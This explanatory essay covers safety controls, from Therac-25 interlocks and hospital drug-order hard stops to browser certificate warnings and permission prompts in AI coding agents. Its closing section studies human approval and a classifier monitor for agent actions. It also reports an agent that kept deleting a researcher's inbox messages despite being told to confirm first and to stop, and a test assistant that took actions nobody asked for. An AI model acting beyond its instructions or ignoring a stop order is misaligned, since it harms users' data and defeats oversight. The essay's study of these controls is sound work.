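By then the FDA had concluded that software alone could not make the machine safe. One of its directors wrote that his staff could not find every way the program might fail. Edward Miller, another FDA official, pointed out that testing was unlikely to uncover errors that depended on an operator acting within a few seconds, and that these machines had run for thousands of hours without an accident. A consultant who inspected the code found no errors in the parts that controlled beam spreading and energy selection, but he had little confidence in the code because it was so complex. AECL added interlocks for both functions that worked without the computer.

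The final plan of July 1987 also included a hardware circuit that halts the beam after one unsafe pulse. The old program cut the power automatically, but only after three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds. That was far too slow for a beam at the X-ray current. At an illustrative rate of 100 pulses a second, 30 pulses would reach the patient in that time, compared with one with the new circuit.

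The new circuit worked independently of the software but still took its signal from the ion chambers. No ion chamber was in the beam's path when the turntable was in the mirror position, which is a good reason for the separate turntable interlock that the FDA demanded. The plan prevented the beam from starting in that position and gave operators an independent display of where the turntable was. Any dose-related interruption now suspended treatment and required the operator to re-enter every setting.

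### Independence, safe failure and overrides

An interlock needs to be independent of the system it guards, so that one fault cannot disable both. Physicists in Vancouver had already added their own interlock, which checked the current in the electron gun, to protect patients if the program failed. AECL called this interlock redundant, which was true only as long as the program worked, and other users disagreed with AECL.

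Independent hardware can fail too. The International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) *Accidental Overexposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Białystok* (2004) describes an accident in Poland on 27 February 2001. The machine was a Polish version of the French Neptune, apparently the same design from which the Therac-6, the Therac-20's predecessor, was derived. After a power cut, a broken fuse disabled the dose monitoring system, which caused the machine to increase its electron current while the display showed a dose rate below normal. A hardware interlock should have stopped treatment, but one of its diodes had failed and nobody knew. Staff treated five patients before two complaints of itching and burning led them to stop. Bone samples from three patients indicated doses as high as 6,000 to 8,000 rads.

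A safe interlock stops the machine when one of its own parts fails, just as a British train's warning horn sounds if the trackside electromagnet loses power. If an interlock can fail silently, somebody must test it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an interlock and the monitoring system each fail once in ten years, independently of each other. If technicians test the interlock once a year, a hidden fault lasts six months on average. The expected rate at which the monitoring system fails during such a period is

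0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.005 a year,

or once in 200 years. With a test every day, it falls to about once in 73,000 years. The international standard that the IAEA cites goes further and requires a test before or between irradiations. The Polish machine predated that standard. For existing machines, the IAEA suggested that a warning notice might be necessary, with instructions for staff to check the interlocks themselves, which is an administrative control.

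The third weakness is ease of override, where the repaired Therac-25 differed most from the original. Operators could clear the original machine's pause with one keystroke. Under AECL's first repair plan, only administrative staff could reset the new pulse circuit, so an operator in a hurry to finish a treatment could not restart the beam alone. *The Therac-25* (Leveson, 2017) states the general principle that actions leading to a safe state should be easy and actions that can lead to a hazard should be hard.

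### More than one cause

The accidents had causes besides the missing interlocks, and Leveson and Turner warn against blaming any single one, whether a programming error or a human error. AECL also had no procedure for following up reports of injuries. When the physicist at Marietta telephoned in 1985 to ask whether the machine could deliver an unspread electron beam, AECL's engineers told him it could not. Other hospitals did not learn of the Marietta accident until later accidents had happened. Correcting one programming error after the accidents at Tyler would not have removed the different error behind the second Yakima accident.

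Experts disagree about how much the error messages mattered. Leveson and Turner call the user interface "a side issue", although they criticise AECL for making data entry easier at the expense of safety. *Therac-25 Accidents* (2024), a medical physicist's account, lists the poor interface and the obscure message among the causes, along with the machine's failure to shut down permanently after detecting a serious problem. The second Tyler death supports Leveson and Turner's view, because nothing the operator did after the message appeared could have changed the outcome. The Hamilton accident fits the physicist's account better, because a permanent shutdown would have prevented four further attempts at treatment.

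Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson found that engineers in medicine, aviation, nuclear power and weapons were still replacing hardware interlocks with software, and that software often controlled the hardware interlocks that remained. Radiation overdoses had continued, and some operators were blamed even though they had been unable to see or react to the error messages. She also noted that most accidents involving software come from flawed requirements rather than coding errors, which makes the Therac-25 unusual. One newer system she had reviewed had an interface that let operators turn off alarms without showing that they were off.

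## Hospital drug orders: alerts that can be dismissed and alerts that block

Hospital prescribing software, like the Therac-25, often interrupts its users with messages, most of which they dismiss. The software checks each drug order against the patient's record for allergies, wrong doses and dangerous combinations. When it finds a problem, it can either warn the doctor or block the order.

A soft stop is an alert that the doctor can dismiss, sometimes after giving a reason, so it is a confirmation prompt. A hard stop blocks the order. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* describes work by Yale researchers, who reserve "hard stop" for alerts that nobody can bypass or that only a third party, such as a pharmacist, can lift. Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, also uses "nearly hard stop" for a block that the doctor can lift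 only by "a deliberately inconvenient method".

### How often doctors override soft stops

O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, pooled studies of alerts about interactions between drugs and found that clinicians overrode 79.8% of the alerts (95% interval 73.0–86.7%). Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), a meta-analysis of 16 articles, found a higher rate, 90% (85–95%).

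Many of these overrides are correct. *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), cites a review in which the share of alerts that were clinically relevant ranged from 8% to 83%, with most results between 20% and 40%. If 30% of alerts are relevant, a doctor who judges every one correctly will still override 70%. Studies disagree widely about how many overrides are justified. In another review that AHRQ cites, evaluators judged that 0% to 95% of overrides of interaction alerts were appropriate. Patients had more adverse drug events after inappropriate overrides than after appropriate ones.

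A high override rate is poor evidence of "alert fatigue", the usual name in hospitals for habituation to alerts. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found instructions for measuring alert fatigue in only one. They describe a study in which interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest rate of overrides. If doctors had stopped reading alerts, they would probably have dismissed every type about equally often. They may instead have underestimated the danger of drug interactions, and showing them fewer alerts would not correct that. Ray's group proposes measuring fatigue as a large and lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline.

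Evidence that interaction alerts protect patients is weak. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, found only eight controlled studies, with 43,413 patients. The alerts changed prescribing modestly (odds ratio 2.08, 1.01–4.27, where a value above 1 favours the alerts) but did not significantly reduce the harm they were meant to prevent (0.86, 0.56–1.34). In a broader review of 69 studies, *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, nearly all the studies reported better prescribing, but the review covers other types of alert, such as those about doses and laboratory results.

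### A randomised trial of a nearly hard stop

Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania expected blocking an order to work better than showing a message. They chose warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which makes patients on warfarin much more likely to bleed. Doctors seldom have good reason to prescribe the two together. Strom called the interaction "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter".

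The researchers published the trial in 2010, and Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe it in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*. It included 1,971 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals, nearly all of them resident physicians. Half of them, chosen at random, got the nearly hard stop. If they ordered one drug for a patient already taking the other, or ordered both together, they saw a message that the software could not process the order. They could lift the block by phoning the pharmacist, or by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection in people with weak immune systems. They entered this reason only seven times. The other half saw no alert, but a pharmacist phoned them about the risk, as was already the hospital's practice.

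The researchers counted a response as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes of the alert, or of when one would have appeared. Clinicians met this criterion after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the group with the block and in 20 of 148 cases (13.5%) in the other group.

AHRQ gives the adjusted odds ratio for reordering as 0.12 (0.045–0.33). Strom and Schinnar describe this as clinicians being 88% less likely to reorder, but 88% is the reduction in the odds. The share of cases with a repeat order fell by about half, from 86.5% to 42.8%. The two measures differ so much because repeat orders were common.

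The ten-minute measure has other problems. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, 78 of the 83 repeat orders in the group with the block were for warfarin. The alert instructed doctors ordering warfarin to stop the antibiotic first, after which the order would go through. A doctor who did so promptly might have counted as a failure. In the other group, a pharmacist's call after ten minutes could not improve the result, even if it led the doctor to cancel one of the drugs.

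The trial also did not compare a hard stop with a soft one, since the alternative was a phone call. AHRQ describes a separate randomised trial in which soft stops failed to reduce prescriptions of drugs that are unsafe with warfarin. The two trials suggest that blocking orders reduced prescribing where a warning alone would not have, though they tested different alerts.

The block's effect was greatest in the first three months and then declined steadily, although the groups still differed at the end. The decline resembles habituation, but doctors may also have learned the quickest way around a block they could lift.

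### Why the trial ended early

The hospital's ethics board was so sure the block would help that it at first questioned whether the trial was fair to the comparison group. It allowed the trial on condition that the researchers check for harm every month. The trial began on 9 August 2006 and was due to run for seven months, but the board ended it on 13 February 2007 because of four patients in the group with the block.

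One patient waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not get the preventive course. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. In the records, the researchers found no infection or blood clot that these gaps could have caused. But only 52 patients in this group had orders that triggered an alert, so about one in 13 had treatment delayed or missed.

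The block may still have done more good than harm. The researchers did not count how many patients bled after taking both drugs, so they could not compare the injuries prevented with the treatment delayed. Strom and Schinnar say that finding out would require a further review of medical records.

The hospitals went back to phone calls from pharmacists. Penn Medicine reported that about 300 patients a year still received both drugs, and that this was sometimes justified, for example for patients with HIV.

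### Hard stops in other hospitals

The Yale researchers reviewed 32 articles on hard stops. TechTarget reports that 11 of the 15 studies that measured how care was delivered showed an improvement, as did half of those that measured patients' health. Four studies compared hard stops with soft ones, and hard stops did better in three. The fourth tested reminders to renew orders for physically restraining a patient, and both kinds worked equally well. None of the four compared how many patients came to harm.

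One of the best results comes from cancer care, where chemotherapy can reactivate a dormant hepatitis B infection, so doctors should test for the virus first. AHRQ cites a study in which a hard stop that required the test was associated with a rise in screening from 40.2% to 99.3%. The share of patients who received preventive treatment rose from 39.2% to 95.8%, and severe flare-ups of liver disease became less common. Doctors can satisfy this hard stop by ordering a blood test and still give the chemotherapy, whereas the Philadelphia alert required them to give up one of the two drugs or argue for an exception.

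Users evaded some of the other hard stops. Of the ten studies in the Yale review that assessed user acceptance, three found it poor, much as drivers had rejected the ignition interlock. When one hospital required doctors to record the purpose of chemotherapy in a clinical note template, they avoided the template, and records included the purpose no more often than before. In another study, the researchers suspected that users entered false data to stay below the threshold that triggered the block. In a third, doctors clicked through a required pain assessment by the fastest route, even when this produced contradictory records. False data in a patient's record can mislead anyone who treats the patient later.

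Hospitals had fewer of these problems when they tested a hard stop with its users and revised it quickly. One study attributed users' acceptance of a hard stop to how rarely it appeared.

Software can also remove a choice. *Economic impact of clinical decision support interventions based on electronic health records* describes three studies in which hospitals deleted certain options, such as a laboratory test, from the ordering screen or from clinicians' lists of preferred tests. Laboratory testing and spending fell in all three. These results do not show whether any patient missed a test that would have helped.

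### Removing concentrated potassium chloride from wards

Taking concentrated potassium chloride off ordinary wards is the standard example of removing a hazard in a hospital. Patients with low potassium need the drug, but only diluted and given slowly, because injecting the concentrate can stop the heart. An older trade report, Relias Media's *Keep close tabs on your KCl*, put accidental deaths in the United States at five to ten a year. Many hospitals kept the concentrate on ordinary wards, where nurses diluted it. Its ampoules often looked like those of salt solution or sterile water, which nurses use to flush drips and dissolve drugs.

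Some hospitals relied on warnings, such as a large Israeli hospital that, before it changed its policy, supplied potassium concentrate to every ward in a separate cupboard with a high-alert sticker (*Introducing a change in hospital policy using FMEA methodology as a tool*). Other hospitals removed the concentrate from the wards. In *Fatal Potassium Error* (Brauer, 1987), a doctor describes how his hospital moved all the vials to the pharmacy, even from the operating rooms and intensive care, after a patient received the concentrate instead of a diuretic and died. The pharmacy then supplied the drug already diluted.

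The measure eliminates the hazard from the ward but not from the hospital, and it substitutes a more dilute solution at the bedside. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *High risk medication alert intravenous potassium chloride* (2021) quotes the patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape, who considered the measure one of the best examples of a forcing function, "a procedure that makes a certain type of error impossible".

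In July 2002 the National Patient Safety Agency told hospitals in England and Wales to restrict potassium chloride concentrate to intensive care and similar units, lock it away and record its use. Lankshear, Sheldon and colleagues (2005), in *Evaluation of the implementation of the alert*, inspected 207 clinical areas in 20 hospital trusts a few months later. They found the concentrate in only 5 of the 125 areas not authorised to hold it, and only one of the five was a general medical ward. Only 30% of the junior doctors interviewed knew of the alert, but the restriction can keep ampoules off a ward whether or not the doctors there know about it.

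Compliance with the rule about records was lower. Of the 87 areas that held the concentrate, 20 had errors such as a missing second signature or no record at all. Both rules came from the same alert, but 4% of the areas broke the storage restriction and 23% broke the recording rule. The trusts had about six weeks' notice of the inspection, which may have improved both figures.

Lankshear's group measured compliance, not deaths. The most encouraging figure on deaths comes from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American non-profit that collects reports of drug errors. According to *Asking These Questions Can Save a Life!*, ISMP reported in June 2021 the first accidental death in 14 years from an injection of undiluted potassium chloride. At the earlier rate of five to ten deaths a year, there would have been 70 to 140 over that period. The comparison is rough because that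 rate is old and hospitals do not report every error, but a fall of that size is hard to attribute to poor reporting alone.

The patient who died was in intensive care, and the hospital kept its vials of concentrated potassium chloride only in the pharmacy. During a resuscitation attempt, a pharmacist asked for a vial, someone brought it to the room, and after a series of misunderstandings someone injected it undiluted. The restriction normally kept the drug out of reach, but staff could still get it by asking. PSNet's *Administration of concentrated potassium chloride for injection during a code* (2021) notes that ISMP's recommendations centred on teams and communication, which are administrative controls.

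Errors with potassium also continue elsewhere. *Focus on patient safety*, from France's Haute Autorité de Santé, counts ten serious events in one national database and 150 in another, despite numerous guidelines. *Evaluating the Severity of Reported Potassium-Related Errors*, a 2026 study, analysed 440 incidents. A third involved the wrong concentration, and none of these had serious consequences for the patient, but one of the 41 cases in which staff failed to give potassium did.

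### How health care ranks its controls

Health care has its own versions of the hierarchy. The National Center for Patient Safety at the US Department of Veterans Affairs sorts the changes that hospitals can make after an accident into stronger, intermediate and weaker actions. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) ranks ways to prevent drug errors by how little they depend on human attention and memory.

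| Control | Veterans Affairs scale | ISMP list |
|---|---|---|
| Forcing function | Stronger | Top |
| Simpler or standardised process | Stronger | Middle |
| Software change | Intermediate | Near the top, as automation |
| Checklist | Intermediate | Middle |
| Warning or alert | Weaker | Middle |
| New rule or policy | Weaker | Near the bottom |
| Training | Weaker | Near the bottom |

The Veterans Affairs scale and the ISMP ranking both put forcing functions first and training low, but the Veterans Affairs scale groups warnings with training, while ISMP ranks them above it. An alert in prescribing software is hard to grade on the Veterans Affairs scale because it is both a software change and a warning. The override rates suggest that a soft stop belongs with the warnings. A hard stop runs on the same software but works as a forcing function, so the grade should depend on what a doctor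 must do to get past the message.

### When a block is better than a prompt

An alert that blocks a drug order prevents more wrong orders than one that can be dismissed, but it also delays legitimate orders. Whether blocking is worthwhile depends on how many of the blocked orders are legitimate and how much harm the delays do.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a prompt stops 20% of wrong orders and delays no legitimate ones, while a block stops 90% of wrong orders and delays every legitimate one. Let *p* be the share of the orders that are legitimate, *H* the average harm from a wrong order that goes through, and *D* the average harm from delaying a legitimate one. The block stops an extra 70% of the wrong orders, so it does more good than harm when

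0.7 × (1 − *p*) × *H* > *p* × *D*.

If 5% of the orders are legitimate, the block is better as long as a wrong order does at least 8% as much harm as a delay. If half are legitimate, a wrong order must do about 1.4 times as much harm as a delay, and if 90% are, about 13 times as much.

Removing undiluted potassium chloride from general wards is easy to justify, because hardly anyone there needs it urgently and injecting it by mistake can kill. Removing it is harder to justify in heart surgery, where potassium levels can fall quickly and the team uses large volumes of it. A British minister told Parliament that procedures such as cardiac bypass required the concentrate (Hansard, 2004). Perhaps 20% to 40% of interaction alerts are relevant, so making most of them block would mainly obstruct legitimate orders. The warfarin alert falls between these cases, and the trial did not measure the harms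 of blocking and not blocking well enough to show whether a block is justified.

Hospitals can also change *D* by making exceptions quicker to obtain. Brauer's hospital could remove potassium chloride from intensive care because its pharmacy prepared drips 24 hours a day. None of the 20 trusts that Lankshear and colleagues visited had a pharmacy open all night. A ward sister called the procedure for getting the concentrate after hours "ridiculous".

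## Browser security warnings: when people heed them and when the override was removed

A web browser shows a full-page warning when it cannot confirm that it has reached the site a person asked for. On most sites the person can click through, which makes the warning a confirmation prompt, like a soft stop on a drug order, but on some sites the browser doesn't allow this. Browser makers can count how people respond on millions of computers, so there is far more data on these warnings than from the trials of seat belt reminders or drug alerts.

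### What a certificate warning means

Most sites use HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's basic protocol, HTTP. Encryption protects people only if the browser has connected to the real site, not an impostor. Each site therefore has a certificate, a digital document that identifies it and is signed by an organisation that browsers trust. As Acer, Stark and colleagues explain in *Where the Wild Warnings Are* (2017), the browser looks for a chain of signatures from the site's certificate to a trusted certificate stored on the device. It also checks that the certificate names the right site and has not expired. If a check fails, the browser shows a warning and loads nothing from the site.

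The possible attacker is somewhere between the computer and the site, for example on an airport's Wi-Fi network. Anyone who clicks through during an attack lets the attacker read and alter the data. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) mentions real cases, including warnings that Syrians saw when their telecoms ministry allegedly attacked Facebook users. Banks rarely make mistakes with their certificates, so a warning on a bank's site is more likely to signal an attack. Yet the paper cites interviews in which people thought it safe to ignore such a warning because banks have good security.

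Most warnings have a harmless cause. Acer's group analysed 361 million error reports that Chrome users volunteered between April 2016 and March 2017. Faults at the site, such as an expired certificate, accounted for 31.2% of the reports, and faults in the user's device or network accounted for 31.6%. Their software could not classify the rest, so the researchers examined 100 of these by hand and attributed 37 to the site and 51 to the device or network. If the same proportions hold for all the unclassified reports, sites account for roughly 45% of all reports, and devices and networks for roughly 51%.

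Wrong clocks caused a third of the reports on Windows, because they can make a valid certificate look expired or not yet valid. Hotel Wi-Fi log-in pages and school web filters also set off warnings by intercepting the connection. Governments ran 65 of the 100 sites whose faults produced the most reports. The data cannot show how many warnings were caused by real attacks, since an attacker who controls the connection can also block the report.

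### How often people click through

Laboratory studies had suggested that people click through most certificate warnings, but in one study over 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded 25.4 million warnings that people met in ordinary browsing in May and June 2013. These were certificate warnings, malware warnings (for sites that spread harmful software) and phishing warnings (for sites that trick people into revealing passwords).

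| Warning | Clicked through in Firefox | Clicked through in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

In five of the six cases most people turned back, and the highest rate is almost ten times the lowest, so people do not ignore every warning. The users had all agreed to share data with the browser maker, so they may not be typical. The Firefox figure for certificate warnings is also less certain than the others, because it comes from about 11,000 warnings shown to people testing a pre-release version.

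Accuracy probably explains much of the difference between types of warning. Both browsers took their malware and phishing warnings from a Google list that is almost always right, whereas most certificate warnings are false alarms. Chrome's clickthrough rate for malware warnings varied between 11.2% and 24.9% from week to week. When a page included an advertisement from a listed site, Chrome put a warning in front of the whole page, and people who trusted the page may not have believed the warning. Firefox blocked only the advertisement and showed no warning, which is an engineering control.

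### Why Chrome and Firefox differed

The 37-point gap between the browsers' certificate warnings has several possible causes. One is that Chrome did not let people proceed on certain important sites, including Google, PayPal and Twitter. Such blocks made up 20% of its certificate warnings, compared with 1% in Firefox, and the click-through rates leave them out. If they are included, people got past

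0.80 × 70.2% ≈ 56%

of Chrome's certificate warnings and about 33% of Firefox's, which reduces the gap to about 23 points.

Firefox also remembered a person's decision to proceed, while Chrome showed the same warning on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who turns back from one faulty site and proceeds to a second one nine times. The same behaviour produces a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox (one of two warnings) and 90% in Chrome (nine of ten).

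The browsers may also have had different kinds of users. People using Linux or pre-release versions, who probably have more technical skill, clicked through several warnings more often than other users. But Akhawe and Felt think this explains only a few percentage points of the difference, because the browsers differed much less on malware and phishing warnings.

*Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning* (Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues, 2014) measured the effect of design by showing some Chrome users a copy of Firefox's warning. Chrome assigned the designs at random, and the experiment covered 130,754 warnings. The copy lowered click-through from 67.9% to 56.1%. It left out Firefox's final dialog box, where 15% of the people who reached it turned back, so including the box might have lowered the rate by another 8 points. The researchers concluded that design explained 12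 to 20 points of the original gap between the two browsers' click-through rates.

Many of the details the researchers tested made little difference. Adding a picture of a policeman, a criminal or a traffic light changed the rate by less than two percentage points. Firefox's design required a second click to proceed, but 98% of people who made the first click made the second, so an extra confirmation adds almost nothing if it gives people no new reason to reconsider. The researchers suspected that the wording, layout or choice of default button made Firefox's warning more effective.

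### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose that one certificate warning in 1,000 marks a real attack. Someone who always clicks through is right 999 times and wrong once. Someone who always turns back avoids the attack but gives up 999 pages that were safe to visit. If *c* is the average cost of giving up a page and *H* is the harm from an attack, always turning back is the better policy only when

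*H* > 999 × *c*.

If giving up a page costs 50 cents' worth of time and trouble, an attack has to do about $500 of damage to justify obeying every warning.

People also learn from experience that clicking through is safe. If one warning in 1,000 signals a real attack, someone who sees one warning a week has about a 95% chance (0.999⁵²) of meeting no attack in a year and a 59% chance of meeting none in ten years. Someone who does meet an attack may not notice it, because a stolen password leaves no obvious trace.

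The one-in-1,000 figure is invented, and the true proportion must vary between sites and networks. But the calculation shows why a more frightening page would only partly solve the problem. If browser makers removed 90% of false alarms, about one warning in 101 would be real, and an attack would need to do only about $50 of damage to justify turning back every time.

Akhawe and Felt found signs of this kind of learning. People clicked through Chrome's most common certificate error, an unknown issuer, 81.8% of the time, compared with 57.4% for expired certificates, and they did so faster. This fits habituation, like that of train drivers who cancelled the warning horn by reflex. It could also reflect judgement, since an expired certificate often appears on a site that worked the day before and so may surprise people more.

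### Repeated warnings in a brain scanner

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) measured attention to warnings more directly in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*. They scanned the brains of 15 people on five consecutive days while tracking their gaze. Each day the participants saw 40 security warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the others varied, with an added symbol, a red background, or an animation that made them jiggle or grow.

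Activity in the brain's visual processing areas fell as the warnings repeated. Participants' eyes came to rest on an image an average of 9.1 times on the first day and 7.35 times on the fifth. Attention recovered only partly overnight. Attention fell more slowly for the warnings that varied.

The scanner experiment measured attention rather than whether people obeyed warnings, and nobody normally sees 160 warnings a day. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment in which 102 students installed apps on their own phones over three weeks. They told the students to reject any app that requested one of four dangerous permissions, such as deleting photos. At first, students rejected such apps 87% of the time. By the end, students whose warning always looked the same rejected them 55% of the time, and those whose warning varied in appearance did so 76% of the time.

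False alarms alone do not explain this decline, because 37% of the warnings listed a dangerous permission. But the apps were harmless, so the students never suffered for ignoring a warning. Varying the warnings' appearance slowed the decline without stopping it, and three weeks is too short to show whether people eventually ignore varied warnings too. The experiment tested warnings about app permissions, and browser warnings may lose their effect at a different rate.

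### A better warning and fewer false alarms

Felt and colleagues later redesigned Chrome's certificate warning at Google. They removed the technical terms, made the safe choice a bright blue button, and put the option to proceed in a grey link behind the word "Advanced". The share of warnings that people obeyed rose from 37% to 62%. Yet in surveys with 7,537 responses, most people still did not understand the threat. Under Wogalter's model, the warning should have failed because people did not understand it, but the design steered them to the safe choice anyway. Since most certificate warnings are false alarms, many of the additional people who turned back must have given up a safe page.

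Acer and colleagues worked to reduce the false alarms. On Android, 36% of the error reports arose because a site had not sent all the certificates in its chain. Chrome began to fetch the missing ones automatically, and by August 2017 the share had fallen to 3%. This automatic fetching is another engineering control, and users see no message.

Chrome introduced a page for devices with wrong clocks that explained the problem and offered no way to proceed. People corrected the clock in 53% of cases when they saw this page, compared with 3.9% when they saw the ordinary warning. Chrome did not assign the two pages at random. It detected only 68% of wrong clocks at the time, so the groups may have differed in how wrong their clocks were. The difference is still large, and the new page gave people something useful to do. Acer's group expected this and three other fixes to replace about a quarter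 of Chrome's certificate warnings.

### Removing the option to proceed

HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS) turns a certificate warning into a block. A site that uses it sends browsers an instruction to connect only over HTTPS for a set period. If the certificate check then fails, the browser shows an error page with no option to proceed. Browsers normally receive the instruction during a visit, so the first visit is unprotected. To address this, Chrome includes a built-in list of HSTS sites.

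HSTS protects people who would have clicked through the warning out of habit, but it also locks out every visitor when the site's owner forgets to renew a certificate. Like a hospital's hard stop, it is easiest to justify where legitimate exceptions are rare. Site owners choose whether to use HSTS, and the risk of a lockout gives those who do a strong reason to keep their certificates valid.

Site owners cannot prevent faults on the user's side, however. In 2015 a bug in Avast's antivirus software caused an estimated 1.5 million certificate warnings a week, and affected users saw them on every HTTPS site they visited. Such a user can't get into an HSTS site until someone fixes the fault. Automatic repairs and pages that explain how to correct the device's clock therefore matter more when users can't override the warning.

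### Chrome's current warning for unencrypted sites

An unencrypted HTTP site has no certificate to check, so an attacker on the network can read or replace its pages without setting off a certificate warning. The main remedy has been substitution, as site owners replaced HTTP with HTTPS. Thompson, Acer and colleagues report in *HTTPS by default* (2025) that the encrypted share of page loads in Chrome rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020, then levelled off. In 2015, a prompt before every unencrypted page would have interrupted more than half of page loads.

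Chrome instead labelled such pages "Not Secure" in the address bar. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) explain in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that people can overlook the label and that it appears only after the connection has exposed their data. It also never appears when an HTTP address immediately redirects to another page, although an attacker can exploit that first connection too.

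By October 2026 Chrome was asking all users by default for permission before it opened an unencrypted public site. It asks on the first visit and then again only if the person has stayed away for at least two weeks (Pogorelec, 2026, *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt*). Local addresses, such as a home router's settings page, are exempt because they cannot get a publicly trusted certificate and an attacker would have to be on the same network. Google says that nearly 95% of desktop users see no prompt in a given week and fewer than 1% see three or more. It also says Chrome is the first browser to do this by default for everyone.

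The prompt is still a weak control for anyone who decides to click through, and users can turn it off. The connections it flags are unencrypted, but most are not under attack, so people may learn that proceeding is safe, as they did with certificate warnings. Its main advantage is that it appears too rarely for most people to get much practice at dismissing it.

Certificate warnings may become more common for a time in 2027. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announces that from 15 March Chrome will stop trusting certificates that depend on an older type of signing key, as part of the move to cryptography that can withstand quantum computers. Visitors to sites that have not replaced their certificates will see a full-page warning, usually when no attack is under way. After a similar change in early 2017, when Chrome withdrew support for the SHA-1 signature method,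 sites that still used it caused 9.4% of certificate error reports in February and March, but only 2.7% by June.

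## Permission prompts in AI coding agents: what people approve

Chrome's prompt for unencrypted sites interrupts most people less than once a week. An AI coding agent, which carries out programming tasks by editing files and running commands, can ask for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day. Nearly all of these requests are routine, but occasionally approving one would delete someone's data or publish a password. Much of the evidence on how people answer concerns Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic.

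### What a permission prompt requires

A user gives Claude Code a task in ordinary language, such as fixing a failing test, and its language model proposes one action after another. In what Anthropic's current documentation calls Manual mode, before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network, the program displays the action and waits for the user to approve or refuse it. The user can also approve a command and turn off prompts for similar commands.

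New sessions of Anthropic's coding agent started with the user reviewing actions until August 2026, when the company began to make "auto mode" the default. In auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code also offer a choice between human and automated approval.

Like an interlock, a permission prompt blocks an action, but it lets the command run as soon as someone clicks "yes", whether or not the command is safe. The click shows only that a person was there, as when a train driver presses the button that cancels the warning horn. The interlock on the repaired Therac-25, by contrast, kept the beam off while the turntable was in the mirror position, whatever the operator believed.

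A permission prompt is an administrative control, because it works only if the user reads the request and judges it correctly. It ranks with warnings, though it is stronger than most of them. Work stops until someone answers, so nobody can overlook the prompt, and the command does not run if the user is away. The prompt also shows the exact action, which a printed sign can't do. But the user must still understand the command and decide to refuse it, and approving is the quickest way to get back to work.

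An instruction to an agent is a weaker control than a permission prompt, because the agent can break the instruction, whereas the prompt is part of the software that carries out the agent's commands. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who instructed an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to.

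### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, whom a research vendor recruited for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded the tester's answer, and nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved.

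The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also gives the number that only one of the two stopped, and subtraction supplies the rest:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Both checks together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. Adding a human reviewer to the classifier would have raised the share by only 0.6 percentage points, while requiring a prompt for every command. If the testers' refusals had been unrelated to the classifier's decisions, the testers would have caught about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They caught 6, so the commands the classifier missed were probably harder for people to recognise too.

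Testers also stopped a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like the habituation that Vance and colleagues measured in students installing apps. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached a fiftieth prompt may have been quicker to approve from the start.

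The testers had no files of their own at stake, which probably made them less careful than developers at work. Laboratory studies of browser warnings had the same weakness. But people may take more care than usual when they know someone is evaluating them.

### Independent experiments

Two studies by researchers outside Anthropic found that people refuse more often than Anthropic's testers did, but still approve many requests they should refuse. Yan recruited 113 people without a software background to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these, or about 68% excluding a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which did little harm and which 30 of 34 people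 allowed.

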